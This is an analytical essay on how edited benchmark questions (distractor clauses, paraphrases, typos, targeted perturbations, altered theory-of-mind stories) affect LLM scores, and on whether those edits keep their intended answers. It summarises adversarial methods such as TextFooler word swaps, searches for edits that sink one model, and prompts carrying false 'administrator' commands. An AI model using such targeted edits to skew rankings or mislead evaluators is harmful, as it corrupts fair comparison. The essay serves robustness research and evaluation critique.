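Applying a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of Romanou and colleagues' comparisons. Some of these changes mean little because several models started with nearly equal scores. Three of them averaged 46.9%, 47.6% and 48.7% without worked examples in the prompt, so a shift of a point or two could change their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) also found that rewording changed the rankings of the 23 models it studied. Replacing words hurt performance more than changing sentence structure. Larger models weren't always more robust to rewording, and on MMLU they were less robust.

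Edits can change a ranking much more when someone chooses them to do so. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* describes a search for small edits to MMLU questions that change one model's answer but leave other models' answers unchanged. The researchers targeted Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in turn. The target's accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points, while the accuracy of the models used as references in the search fell by at most 4.

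The reference models' accuracy dropped only slightly, partly because the method rejected edits that changed their answers. Models that played no part in the search provide better evidence. The edits lowered their accuracy by at most 10 points, so the weaknesses they exposed were mostly specific to the target. Gemma was sensitive to mild changes such as near-synonyms and different capitalization. Qwen more often failed when a cruder substitution damaged a key term, and some of those edits may have made the question unclear for people too.

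Suppose two models score 70% and 60% on the original questions. Edits aimed at the first model might lower its score to 30% and the second's only to 55%, which would reverse the ranking. Edits aimed at the second would widen the first model's lead. Neither result shows which model is more reliable in general, because the outcome depended on which model the edits targeted. For a fair ranking, the tester has to choose the edits without looking at any model's answers, or search equally hard for edits against each model. Searching against each model compares the models at their worst, and their order may be different in ordinary use.

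### Edits of increasing strength

Most tests apply an edit at a single strength, so they can't show whether a model's accuracy declines slowly or drops suddenly. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) edited the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways at up to five levels. A language model wrote the edits, and automatic checks, some also done by language models, accepted 4,473 of 5,673.

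The main score, called Stability, gives more weight to larger edits:

Stability = Σ(correct × size) / Σ(size)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and "size" is the share of the text that changed, measured by comparing characters. If a model passes a test of size 0.1 and fails one of size 0.4, its accuracy is 50% but its Stability is 20%. The table gives Stability as a percentage for four of the seven kinds of edit, with accuracy on the originals for comparison.

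| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Typos sharply lowered Phi-4-mini's score, while irrelevant sentences lowered only GPT-4o-mini's. One overall score would hide this difference. Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. They range from a mild hint to use the wrong operation to a false command from an "administrator", and they are the least like harmless edits because a model might reasonably obey some of them.

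Golsefid also found each model's collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the originals. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences and the second level of conflicting instructions. The two stronger models collapsed only at the fifth level of conflicting instructions, and did not collapse at any level of paraphrasing, noise or irrelevant text.

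One set of edits made the questions impossible to answer, so the correct response was to point out the problem. All four models usually did so when information was missing. When the question had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise tended to calculate an answer. GPT-4o-mini graded these replies, including its own, and Golsefid acknowledges that nobody had checked a sample of the grades against human judgement.

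Despite its name, Stability measures whether answers are correct, while a flip rate measures whether they change. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its difficulty, because a long irrelevant sentence changes more characters than a misleading word does but may be easier for a model to handle.

### Do these edits matter in everyday use?

Even if these results are correct, they may not matter much in practice. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that easy questions are a small part of what people ask, and that a high score on them is weak evidence of how well a model handles messy research or a long programming task. Scores also depend on how much reasoning effort the model uses.

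The objection is stronger for edits that someone had to search for. If such an edit makes a model fail 40% of the time but appears in only one question in 10,000, it adds 0.004 percentage points to the model's error rate. Typos that lower accuracy by 4 points and appear in half of all questions would add 2 points.

*perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for editing test questions, offers the reply that tests using only clean text can overstate how robust a model is, because real users make typos, capitalize inconsistently and phrase the same question in different ways. This is convincing for ordinary edits, but it doesn't cover edits found by searching, which matter mainly when someone has a reason to look for them, such as an attacker or a company that wants a rival's model to score badly.

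Small error rates also matter more in long tasks, because they compound over the steps. However, models can often check and repair their own work during these tasks, and Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions.

A tester could meet the objection more fully by drawing questions from real use and weighting each kind of edit by how often it occurs. Kelly and colleagues instead started from mistakes that people had shared online, and people tend to share mistakes because they are surprising, whether or not they are common.

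## Does the edited question keep its intended answer?

A distractor clause preserves a question's answer only if careful readers agree that it does. The accuracy drops on GSM-NoOp therefore support the pattern-matching view only if such readers would agree that its added clauses leave the answers unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, but they printed three of them with the models' answers.

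| Question, shortened | Added clause | Intended answer | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 | 185 (o1-mini and Llama3-8B) |
| Liam buys 24 erasers, 10 notebooks and some paper at today's prices. How much should he pay now? | Because of inflation, prices were 10% lower last year | $291 | $261.90 (o1-preview) |
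| A loaf costs $9 and a muffin $3. We buy ten of each. How much more do the loaves cost? | We plan to donate three loaves and two muffins | $60 | $39 (o1-mini and o1-preview) |

Subtracting the five smaller kiwis is understandable but hard to defend. The question doesn't mention throwing anything away, and almost any pile of fruit has some pieces that are a bit smaller than average. A reader might still suppose that Oliver threw the small kiwis away, because the clause about them begins with "but", which usually introduces a qualification. o1-mini gave no such interpretation and simply wrote that it needed to subtract the five kiwis.

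o1-preview's answer to Liam's question looks worse the more charitably one reads the clause. Suppose inflation matters because the listed prices are last year's. Liam would then pay more now, about $323 (291 ÷ 0.9), and not less. o1-preview even labelled its reduced figures as last year's prices, then gave their total as the amount he should pay today.

The models' wrong answer is easiest to defend in the question about the loaves. In the full question, the donation clause begins with "if" and comes at the end, where a reader would expect a condition that affects the answer. A reader could take the question to be about the food that the buyers keep, which is worth $63 in loaves and $24 in muffins, a difference of $39. One model's explanation refers to the cost of "what you're actually keeping". The literal answer is still $60, because a later donation doesn't change what the loaves cost.

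Mirzadeh and colleagues chose these questions as illustrations, so they can't show how common ambiguity is in the whole set.

### Why readers use a stray fact

Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, described the habit behind such readings. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and he listed maxims that a cooperative speaker follows. One, usually called the maxim of relevance, is to be relevant. Listeners rely on it to work out what a speaker means but doesn't say. Suppose Ana asks whether the shop has bread and Ben replies, "It closes at six." Ben hasn't literally answered her, but Ana assumes he had a reason to mention the closing time and concludes that she can probably buy bread if she hurries.

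The same inference can lead a reader to subtract the small kiwis:

1. The questioner mentioned that five kiwis were small.
2. Their size makes no difference to a count of all the kiwis.
3. A cooperative questioner wouldn't mention it for no reason.
4. So the questioner probably wants a count that leaves them out.

Mirzadeh and colleagues designed the clauses added in GSM-NoOp to seem relevant when they aren't, which encourages readers to infer that they should use them. A reader has better reason to use a clause the more relevant it seems.

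Grice also pointed out that a speaker can cancel this kind of inference. Ben could add, "But I don't know whether they have any bread." A tester can do the same by warning the solver that some of the information may be irrelevant. If a model used a clause only because details in a question are usually relevant, the warning should restore most of its accuracy.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested such a warning in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They built a test set, GSM-IC, by adding one irrelevant sentence at a time to 100 GSM8K problems, and ran it on two older OpenAI models. One of them, Codex, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the edited ones when it wrote out its steps. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy on the edited problems to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the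 loss. With three other prompt styles, the warning recovered 8% to 19% of the loss. Trust in the questioner therefore seems to explain only a small part of these drops.

Codex's answers also suggest that many of its errors were slips rather than different interpretations of the question. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 in a year. The edit adds a sentence about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With three styles of prompt, Codex answered $96, $192 and $960, and no sensible reading of the added sentence leads to any of these. A model that had settled on one interpretation would also tend to repeat its answer, but taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%.

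Codex solved 63.1% of the problems when the added sentence was on the same topic and 80.7% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. People would also find a sentence on the same topic harder to dismiss. But a shoe size is clearly irrelevant to how many fairground tickets someone should buy, and even sentences like this seem to have lowered accuracy by about 14 points. The true loss may be smaller, because Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one style of prompt had already solved. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, and any change to the question could have undone them.

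### The 2026 audit

The 2026 audit that objected to the clause about small apricots tried to measure how much of the GSM-NoOp drop came from ambiguity. Apple hadn't released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers took ten versions of each of the 100 GSM-Symbolic questions and had Claude Opus 4.6 add a distractor clause to every one. They gave it the three published questions above as style examples and told it to avoid ambiguity. After they removed malformed results, 945 questions remained.

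Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. For the main results, the researchers kept only the 117 questions (12.4%) whose clauses GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant. They preferred GPT-5.5's labels because it belongs to a different family from the model that wrote the clauses.

| Kept as truly irrelevant | Removed as ambiguous |
|---|---|
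| The store gives 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors (the order is smaller) | Officials later confirmed that three of a player's baskets were worth two points, not three |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later total) | The goods were on sale for €12 each last month |
| Four of the boys have sisters among the girls | The same bags held 8 kg each last season |

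The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with eight worked examples in the prompt, as in the original study. On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy fell by nearly the same amount as in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that it was reasonable for the models to use information that might matter.

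The result for GPT-4o is the most useful for the dispute about the 2024 scores. The researchers tested the version that was current when the original study came out, so the drop disappeared because they changed the set of questions, not because the model had improved.

The new clauses may differ from Apple's. The researchers argue that the two sets must be similar because they caused similar drops in accuracy. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a set with many ambiguous clauses and a set with many clear but tempting ones could lower accuracy by the same amount.

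The audit is also small. If its 117 questions were independent, an accuracy of 95% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because up to ten questions can come from the same template. The audit is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o loses far less than the original 32 points on questions of this kind, but a loss of a few points is still possible.

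The two checking models also agreed only weakly. The researchers measured their agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of clauses on which the checkers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.32 in the audit.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because GPT-5.5 was stricter. It accepted 117 of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 340, or 36%. If the reported kappa compares accepting a clause with rejecting it, the two models agreed on about 73% of the clauses, and Opus accepted roughly 100 of GPT-5.5's 117. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, so the result doesn't depend on 117 questions alone. But Opus was the less independent judge, because it had written the clauses and was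 one of the models under test.

The removed clauses raise a more serious doubt. The correction to the basketball score could change the answer, so the researchers were right to leave it out. But a careful reader can see that last month's sale price and last season's bags don't apply now, just as last year's prices don't apply to Liam. If GPT-5.5 rejected most clauses like these, the filter removed questions that are clear to people but likely to mislead models, which are the questions a test of distraction needs. Some misleading clauses survived, such as the discount for large orders, which would catch a model that multiplied at every mention of a discount.

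The audit therefore supports two explanations about equally well. The models may have failed mainly on ambiguous questions, or GPT-5.5 may have called questions ambiguous when they were only hard for models. Researchers would have to show the same questions to people to tell which explanation is correct.

### How people handle numbers they don't need

People also use numbers that are irrelevant to the question. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the viewpoint of mathematics education, describes a well-known case in which pupils are told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and are asked how old the captain is. They add the numbers and answer 36.

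According to the review, pupils may know that the answer makes no sense but give a number anyway, because they believe that school problems don't have to make sense and that the teacher expects a number. This reasoning follows the maxim of relevance, in that pupils assume that if a problem mentions sheep and goats, the solver is meant to use them. Pupils also make mistakes on problems that do have an answer but require thinking about the real situation. For example, if 100 people travel in buses with 40 seats, the division gives 2.5, but they need three buses.

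A language model could learn the same expectation from school problems in its training data, since these seldom contain unnecessary numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest much the same cause for the drops on GSM-NoOp. They therefore disagree with the audit less about why models use stray numbers than about how to judge it. The audit treats it as a sensible response to what questions are usually like, while Mirzadeh and colleagues consider it a failure to understand the particular question. Work on the captain problem gives some support to the second judgement, because education researchers understand why pupils answer 36 and still call their method superficial.

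The captain's age problem is only partly comparable to GSM-NoOp, because it can't be solved, whereas every GSM-NoOp question is meant to have an answer. It is more like a question with an essential fact missing, and most models in the GSM-Plus study did very badly on those. When the text said only that a ping-pong player scored "more points" in the second half of a game, one model made up the missing figure and calculated a total.

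There is less direct evidence for adults. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. But when Li and colleagues gave 50 GSM8K problems and their 400 edited versions to three people who had passed a qualifying test, these people got 96.77% of the originals and 98.75% of the edited versions right. Some of the edits added distractor clauses, and even if every mistake on the edited versions had been on those problems, people would have solved about 90% of them.

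However, these figures conflict with others that Li and colleagues report. Anyone with those two scores must have got both questions right in at least 95.5% of the pairs, but the reported figure is 92.11%. The average for the edited questions also falls to 97.65% without the questions that have missing information, which would be possible only if people had scored over 100% on those questions. Either at least one of the figures is wrong, or they don't all cover the same questions. With the lower average, people would still have solved at least 84% of the questions with distractor clauses.

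Hong and colleagues got a similar result with MORE, a set made by applying 44 kinds of edit to five GSM8K problems. When an edit added no reasoning steps, people scored 98.4%, while the models' average fell from 76.0% on the originals to 44.4%. Many of these edits are much larger than a distractor clause, so the result is better evidence about edited questions in general than about distraction.

In both studies, people had already corrected the questions, so the high human scores show that adults can cope with clean edits, but not how they would answer the question about the donated loaves. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for GSM-NoOp, and other researchers can't collect any without the questions.

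### How edited benchmarks check their answers

Most makers of edited benchmarks rely on people to check their questions, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a second model in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. To test whether models had memorized the answers to GSM8K problems in 11 languages, they used a program to change one number in each problem. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer both versions to see how often its answer stayed the same.

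| Edited questions | Who or what checked them | Share corrected or discarded | Agreement between checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC | The researchers | Not given | Not given |
| GSM-Plus | Five trained annotators | 18.85% corrected | 90.02%; Krippendorff's alpha 0.567 |
| MORE | GPT-4, then five doctoral students | After GPT-4's check, 36% needed rewording and 31% had serious faults | Not given |
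| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | None discarded, though its answer stayed the same for about 10% | Only one checker |
| GSM-Symbolic | Programs, people, and a second look at any question that fewer than two models solved | Not given | Not given |
| New clauses in the 2026 audit | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% discarded | Kappa 0.32 |

Human annotators accepted 88.25% of the distractor questions that GPT-4 wrote for GSM-Plus, while GPT-5.5 accepted only 12.4% of those that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for the audit. The audit's clauses were different, imitating a style meant to seem relevant, and they were judged by a different standard. Li and colleagues' annotators checked mainly that the answer stayed the same, whereas the audit removed any clause that a reasonable solver might use. The question about the loaves would probably pass the annotators' check but fail the audit's.

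Clauses that passed the less strict check still confused many models in 2024. Four 13-billion-parameter models with extra training in mathematics lost 32% to 44% of their accuracy on GSM-Plus's distractor questions. In one question, Jack has $100, and Sophia gives him a fifth of her own $100 and then spends $30 of what she has left on a book. Jack therefore ends up with $120, but one of the models subtracted 1/5 and 30 from his $100 and got $69.80. Sophia's purchase can't reasonably affect Jack's money, so ambiguity doesn't justify this answer.

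Some kinds of edit are much harder to write than others. Only 29.76% of GPT-4's reversed questions passed the human check, compared with 97.49% of its paraphrases, a difference that a single overall correction rate doesn't show. A reversed question gives the old answer and asks for one of the old numbers. In the apple problem, it might say that Ana gave away 5 apples and has 7 left, and ask how many she had at first. To write one, GPT-4 had to choose a number that the remaining facts determine and rebuild the question around it.

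The 90.02% agreement between Li and colleagues' annotators is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the questions were acceptable, and two people who approved nearly everything would often agree without reading carefully. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this in much the same way as kappa, was 0.567. Li and colleagues call this relatively reliable, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers not to draw even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67.

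For GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues wrote sentence templates, filled them with names and numbers, and checked by hand that the English was acceptable and the answer hadn't changed. They didn't aim to check that the new facts were plausible. In their first example, Claire will be 20 in two years, Jessica is six years older than Claire, and the question is how old Jessica is. They added that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. The answer is still 24, but the added sentence makes Claire's father only 14 years older than Claire.

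Hong and colleagues had two people revise each question in MORE and two others verify it, but they don't say how often the verifiers disagreed with the revisers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the verifiers caught many faults.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed hard questions by hand instead of deleting them. Deleting every question that models fail would have biased the results in the models' favor. But the checks they describe concern the templates for names and numbers, and the researchers don't mention testing whether readers would think a distractor clause mattered.

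Another approach makes the clause irrelevant by construction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, represent each problem as a graph that shows which quantities depend on which others, and then insert distractors at chosen points. The answer doesn't depend on these distractors, so they can't change it. Models were still significantly sensitive to them, which affected both the steps they chose and their arithmetic. This method protects against a wrong answer key, but not fully against ambiguity. The number of small kiwis would be unconnected to the answer in such a graph, but a reader could still wonder why the questioner mentioned it.

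### When the checker shares the weakness

Using a model to check the questions is circular when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose researchers write 100 clauses that every careful person would ignore, and the model under test wrongly uses 30 of them. Its accuracy should fall by 30 points. But if the checking model judges 25 of those 30 clauses possibly relevant, it will label them ambiguous and the researchers will discard them. The tested model then fails on only 5 of the remaining 75, so the measured drop is about 7 points, and a real weakness in the model is mistaken for a fault in the questions.

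This could have happened in the audit. Its researchers argue that the models responded to what the clauses said, since they ignored the clear ones and used the ambiguous ones. But GPT-5.5 decided which clauses were ambiguous. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o tend to use the same clauses, the labels will match GPT-4o's errors whether or not people find those clauses ambiguous. GPT-5.5 is much stronger, so the two models are less likely to have identical weaknesses, but they could still have similar ones.

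Faulty questions can also get through when the model that wrote them helps to check them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote paraphrases for Liu and colleagues and later helped to check them by answering both the original and paraphrased versions. Its two answers usually agreed in more than 95% of cases. But if a paraphrase was ambiguous, Gemini could easily have interpreted it as matching the original and missed the fault. A separate automatic check made sure that the paraphrase contained the same numbers, but it couldn't detect a change in what the numbers referred to.

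The check on number edits has a different weakness. Gemini gave the same answer to the original and edited versions of about 10% of the questions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the correct answer to those questions hadn't changed. That could be true if the changed number wasn't needed to solve the problem. But Gemini might also have made an error or repeated a memorized answer to the original problem. The study tests whether models memorize such answers, so a model that may have memorized them can't reliably show whether the correct answer changed.

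On the English questions, the largest model Liu and colleagues tested gave the original answer to 20% of the edited versions in at least one of ten attempts, even when it could write out its reasoning. In the check on the same questions, Gemini's answer stayed the same for 10%. Up to half of the apparent memorization could therefore come from edits that left the correct answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as an upper limit.

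A changed answer doesn't prove that the edit worked either. In the problem about Beth's cookies, 16 people share 96 cookies and get six each. Liu and colleagues' program changes most whole numbers by one or two, so it could replace 16 with 17, giving each person about 5.6 cookies. Gemini would give a new answer and the edit would pass, even though the fractional result makes the problem odd.

Li and colleagues looked for a bias of this kind in GPT-4, which had written the first drafts of their edits. It scored 87.36% on its own drafts and 85.58% after annotators had corrected them, and the researchers took the small gap as a sign that any bias was minimal. But the annotators had changed only 18.85% of the questions. If GPT-4 did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, its score on the changed ones must have fallen by about 9 points. Some of those questions may have become harder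 when they were corrected, so the drop isn't proof of bias, but it is worth explaining.

A human check can be circular too, if the checkers see the intended answer before they judge the question. Someone who knows that the answer is 190 will find it easy to ignore the small kiwis. A better check is to give the question to people who haven't seen that answer and count their responses. If 2 people in 100 answer 185, a model that gives the same answer has made an unusual mistake, but if 40 do, the question has two answers and the tester should remove it, however models answer it.

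## Do edited questions read like real ones?

An edited question can have an undisputed answer and still read like something nobody would write. Readers may then misunderstand it, or suspect a mistake and answer the question the writer seems to have meant. They are most likely to suspect a mistake when they know the original, as with a famous riddle.

### How readers rated swapped words

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams asked people to rate text that programs had altered by swapping words. The programs were designed to fool classifiers, models that only sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Each program looked for the words that most affected the classifier's decision and replaced them with supposed synonyms until the decision changed. One program, TextFooler, turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", and "A grating,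 emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick".

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) studied the programs TextFooler and GeneticAttack. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had people screen altered texts for a benchmark. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed readers about the output of nine programs.

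| Study | Texts and raters | Question | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 100 texts per program and dataset, 10 raters each | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1 to 5) | 3.28 for TextFooler, 2.70 for GeneticAttack | – |
| Morris and colleagues | Short film reviews, 1,000 judgements of each kind | Real or computer-altered? | 57% "altered" | 19% "altered" |
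| Wang and colleagues | 5 raters per text, from pools of 33 to 70 people | Which label fits? | 53–71% rejected | – |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 raters, over 3,000 texts | Favourable or unfavourable? | 28% wrong | 11% wrong |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The same | Written by a human or computer-altered? | 60% "altered" | 21% "altered" |

On Morris and colleagues' scale, 4 means the rater agrees that the meaning is the same, and neither program scored that high. Raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also tended to disagree that swapped words kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. If researchers instead ask how "similar" two texts are, people tend to give high ratings to any pair that shares most of its words, even when the meaning has changed.

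Morris and colleagues used a grammar checker, which found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of texts edited by TextFooler and 32% of those edited by GeneticAttack. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), errors also increased in 34.7% of texts when people swapped the words by hand.

Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled people. Their detailed figures for word-swapping programs don't support this. Software removed 77% to 85% of the texts before anyone read them, mostly because they failed to fool a second model or changed too many words. The raters then rejected 53% to 71% of the rest, either because fewer than four of the five agreed on a label or because most chose a new one. These rejections are a high share of the texts the raters read, but only 10%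 to 14% of all the texts.

The texts that passed had the right label, but some still read very oddly. One question asks which people you have never met have "infected" your life the most, where the original word was "influenced".

Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points. Readers chose the right label for 87.5% of the texts from one program but for only 55.4% of those from two others, which is little better than guessing.

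Readers were much more likely to suspect a text when they found it unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which was close to the rate for originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed the answers to their grammar question when they concluded that bad grammar does not arouse suspicion. They asked readers whether each text respects the rules of grammar, but treated "yes" as a report of an error. Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts listed under "yes" and 73.0% of those under "no". If "yes" meant that the grammar was fine, readers suspected texts with bad grammar more often. This would also explain why readers seemed to report fewer errors as the programs changed more words, while grammar software found more.

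Bad edits had made the classifiers look much weaker than they were. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until raters agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. On short film reviews, its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on four other datasets it fell by at least 71 points. Strict rules also block some good edits, so the lower figures may understate the classifiers' weaknesses. The grammar check contributed little to the fall. Removing it alone raised the success rate by less than 2 points, but removing the rule on how close in meaning two words must be raised it to between 53% and 87%.

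These ratings are for edits made by older programs, which chose words by numerical measures of similarity, and raters saw only the edits that had fooled a classifier. Language models write more fluently than those programs did. Li and colleagues' annotators accepted nearly all of GPT-4's paraphrases, though people had to correct many of its other edits. Even a fluent edit can seem wrong to a reader who knows the original.

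### Ullman's changes to false-belief stories

Edits to well-known stories became important in a dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In the classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand false beliefs say Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know the marble has moved.

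Kosinski (2023) at first reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that GPT-3.5 solved such stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) edited each story in four ways and had the model complete sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of". The last column shows the preferred word and the probability the model gave it.

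| Edit | Intended belief | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | In the box | In the chest it was in first, 94% |
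| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | On the box | On the basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | In the box | In the basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the box | In the basket, 99% |

The model was less certain when given a different sentence to complete. After "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", it correctly preferred popcorn for the transparent bag, with a probability of 58%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper had reported an error here as well. He traced the difference to an accidental extra space before one of the sentences, which no reader would notice but which made "chocolate" the preferred answer, with a probability of 53%.

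Some of the intended edits are open to objection. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains anything in particular, so the sentence about her belief has no correct ending, though "chocolate" is still a poor answer.

The edit about Mark keeps a line from the original but makes it plural, so that neither man knows what happened in the room while they were away. John was away when the cat was moved. Mark moved it himself, so a reader may wonder what else happened after he left, and a cat can climb out of a box. In the version with transparent containers, the model had to complete "John will look for the cat in the", which suggests that John can't see the cat.

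The version with the friend's advice is harder to dispute. The story states what is in the bag, that Sam's friend told her so, and that she believed it. Answering "chocolate" means ignoring all three statements.

Ullman acknowledges that some of the errors could come from a poor grasp of the scene rather than of beliefs. He also argues that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be above 99%, but the failure is the most useful result because it shows that the machine hasn't learned a general method of multiplying. A failure on an unnatural story isn't clear enough to support this argument.

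### Kosinski's controls and later tests

Kosinski then revised his test, partly in response to critics. Each of his 40 tasks now had a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief is true. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam looks into the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her to ignore the label. He also added a reversed version of each of the four stories, for example by putting chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". Each of the eight stories had two sentences to complete, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task.

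The controls lowered the scores. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. The scoring is strict. If errors were independent, a model would need to complete about 98% of the sentences correctly to solve 75% of the tasks. In the popcorn task, GPT-4 was almost always right in the version with the cousin's advice, answering "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. It gave that answer 88.5% of the time when Sam looked into the bag.

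Kosinski's version reads more naturally than the transparent bag because it states what Sam does. It is also easier, since the solver doesn't have to infer from the bag's material that she can see the popcorn. GPT-4's success on it is therefore weak evidence that the model would have passed Ullman's version. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the criticism that Ullman built his eight stories from only two of the 40 tasks. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) welcomed the controls but asked for more, to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

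Ullman had assumed that his edits wouldn't affect people's answers. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Both people and models answered the ordinary false-belief stories almost perfectly. GPT models did badly on edits like Ullman's, but the 757 human participants also failed half of them. Strachan and colleagues say that both groups may have stuck to the familiar script or failed to think about physical facts such as transparency. At least some of the edits were therefore poor evidence of a difference between models and people.

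Even an unedited question doesn't always have an obvious answer. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story with four containers, in which Alice leaves a violin in the blue one and her sister moves it to the red one. The blue container got only 59% to 71% of human responses. When asked to predict that share, GPT-5 gave a figure of 80% to 85%. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited research in which 80% to 90% of people chose the original container, but it applied that result to four containers when such studies usually have only two.

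Newer models handle most edits to these stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models failed completely on only two kinds, labeled 2A and 2B. Ullman used the same labels for the transparent containers and for the change from "in" to "on". In one failure, Claude called the edited story "a classic false belief task" and said a character named Adu wouldn't know someone had moved his flower.

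### Recited, or taken for a slip?

A model that gives the familiar answer to an edited puzzle may have reproduced a memorized solution without registering the change. It may also have detected the change but treated it as a probable mistake and answered the original question.

In an old puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that has room for him and only one of them. The wolf would eat the goat, and the goat would eat the cabbage, if he left them alone together, so he has to make seven crossings and bring the goat back once. If an edited version gives the boat room for all three, one crossing is enough. If a model still describes seven, its answer alone doesn't show whether it overlooked the bigger boat or decided that the writer had misremembered the puzzle.

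Assuming that the user made a mistake can be sensible. Suppose 40 people send a chatbot this puzzle with a boat that holds all three, 30 by mistake and 10 on purpose. A model that assumes a mistake will be right three times out of four. People make similar corrections, often without noticing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

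Some experiments can tell the two explanations apart, but others that seem suitable can't.

| Experiment | Result if the model recites | Result if it presumes a slip |
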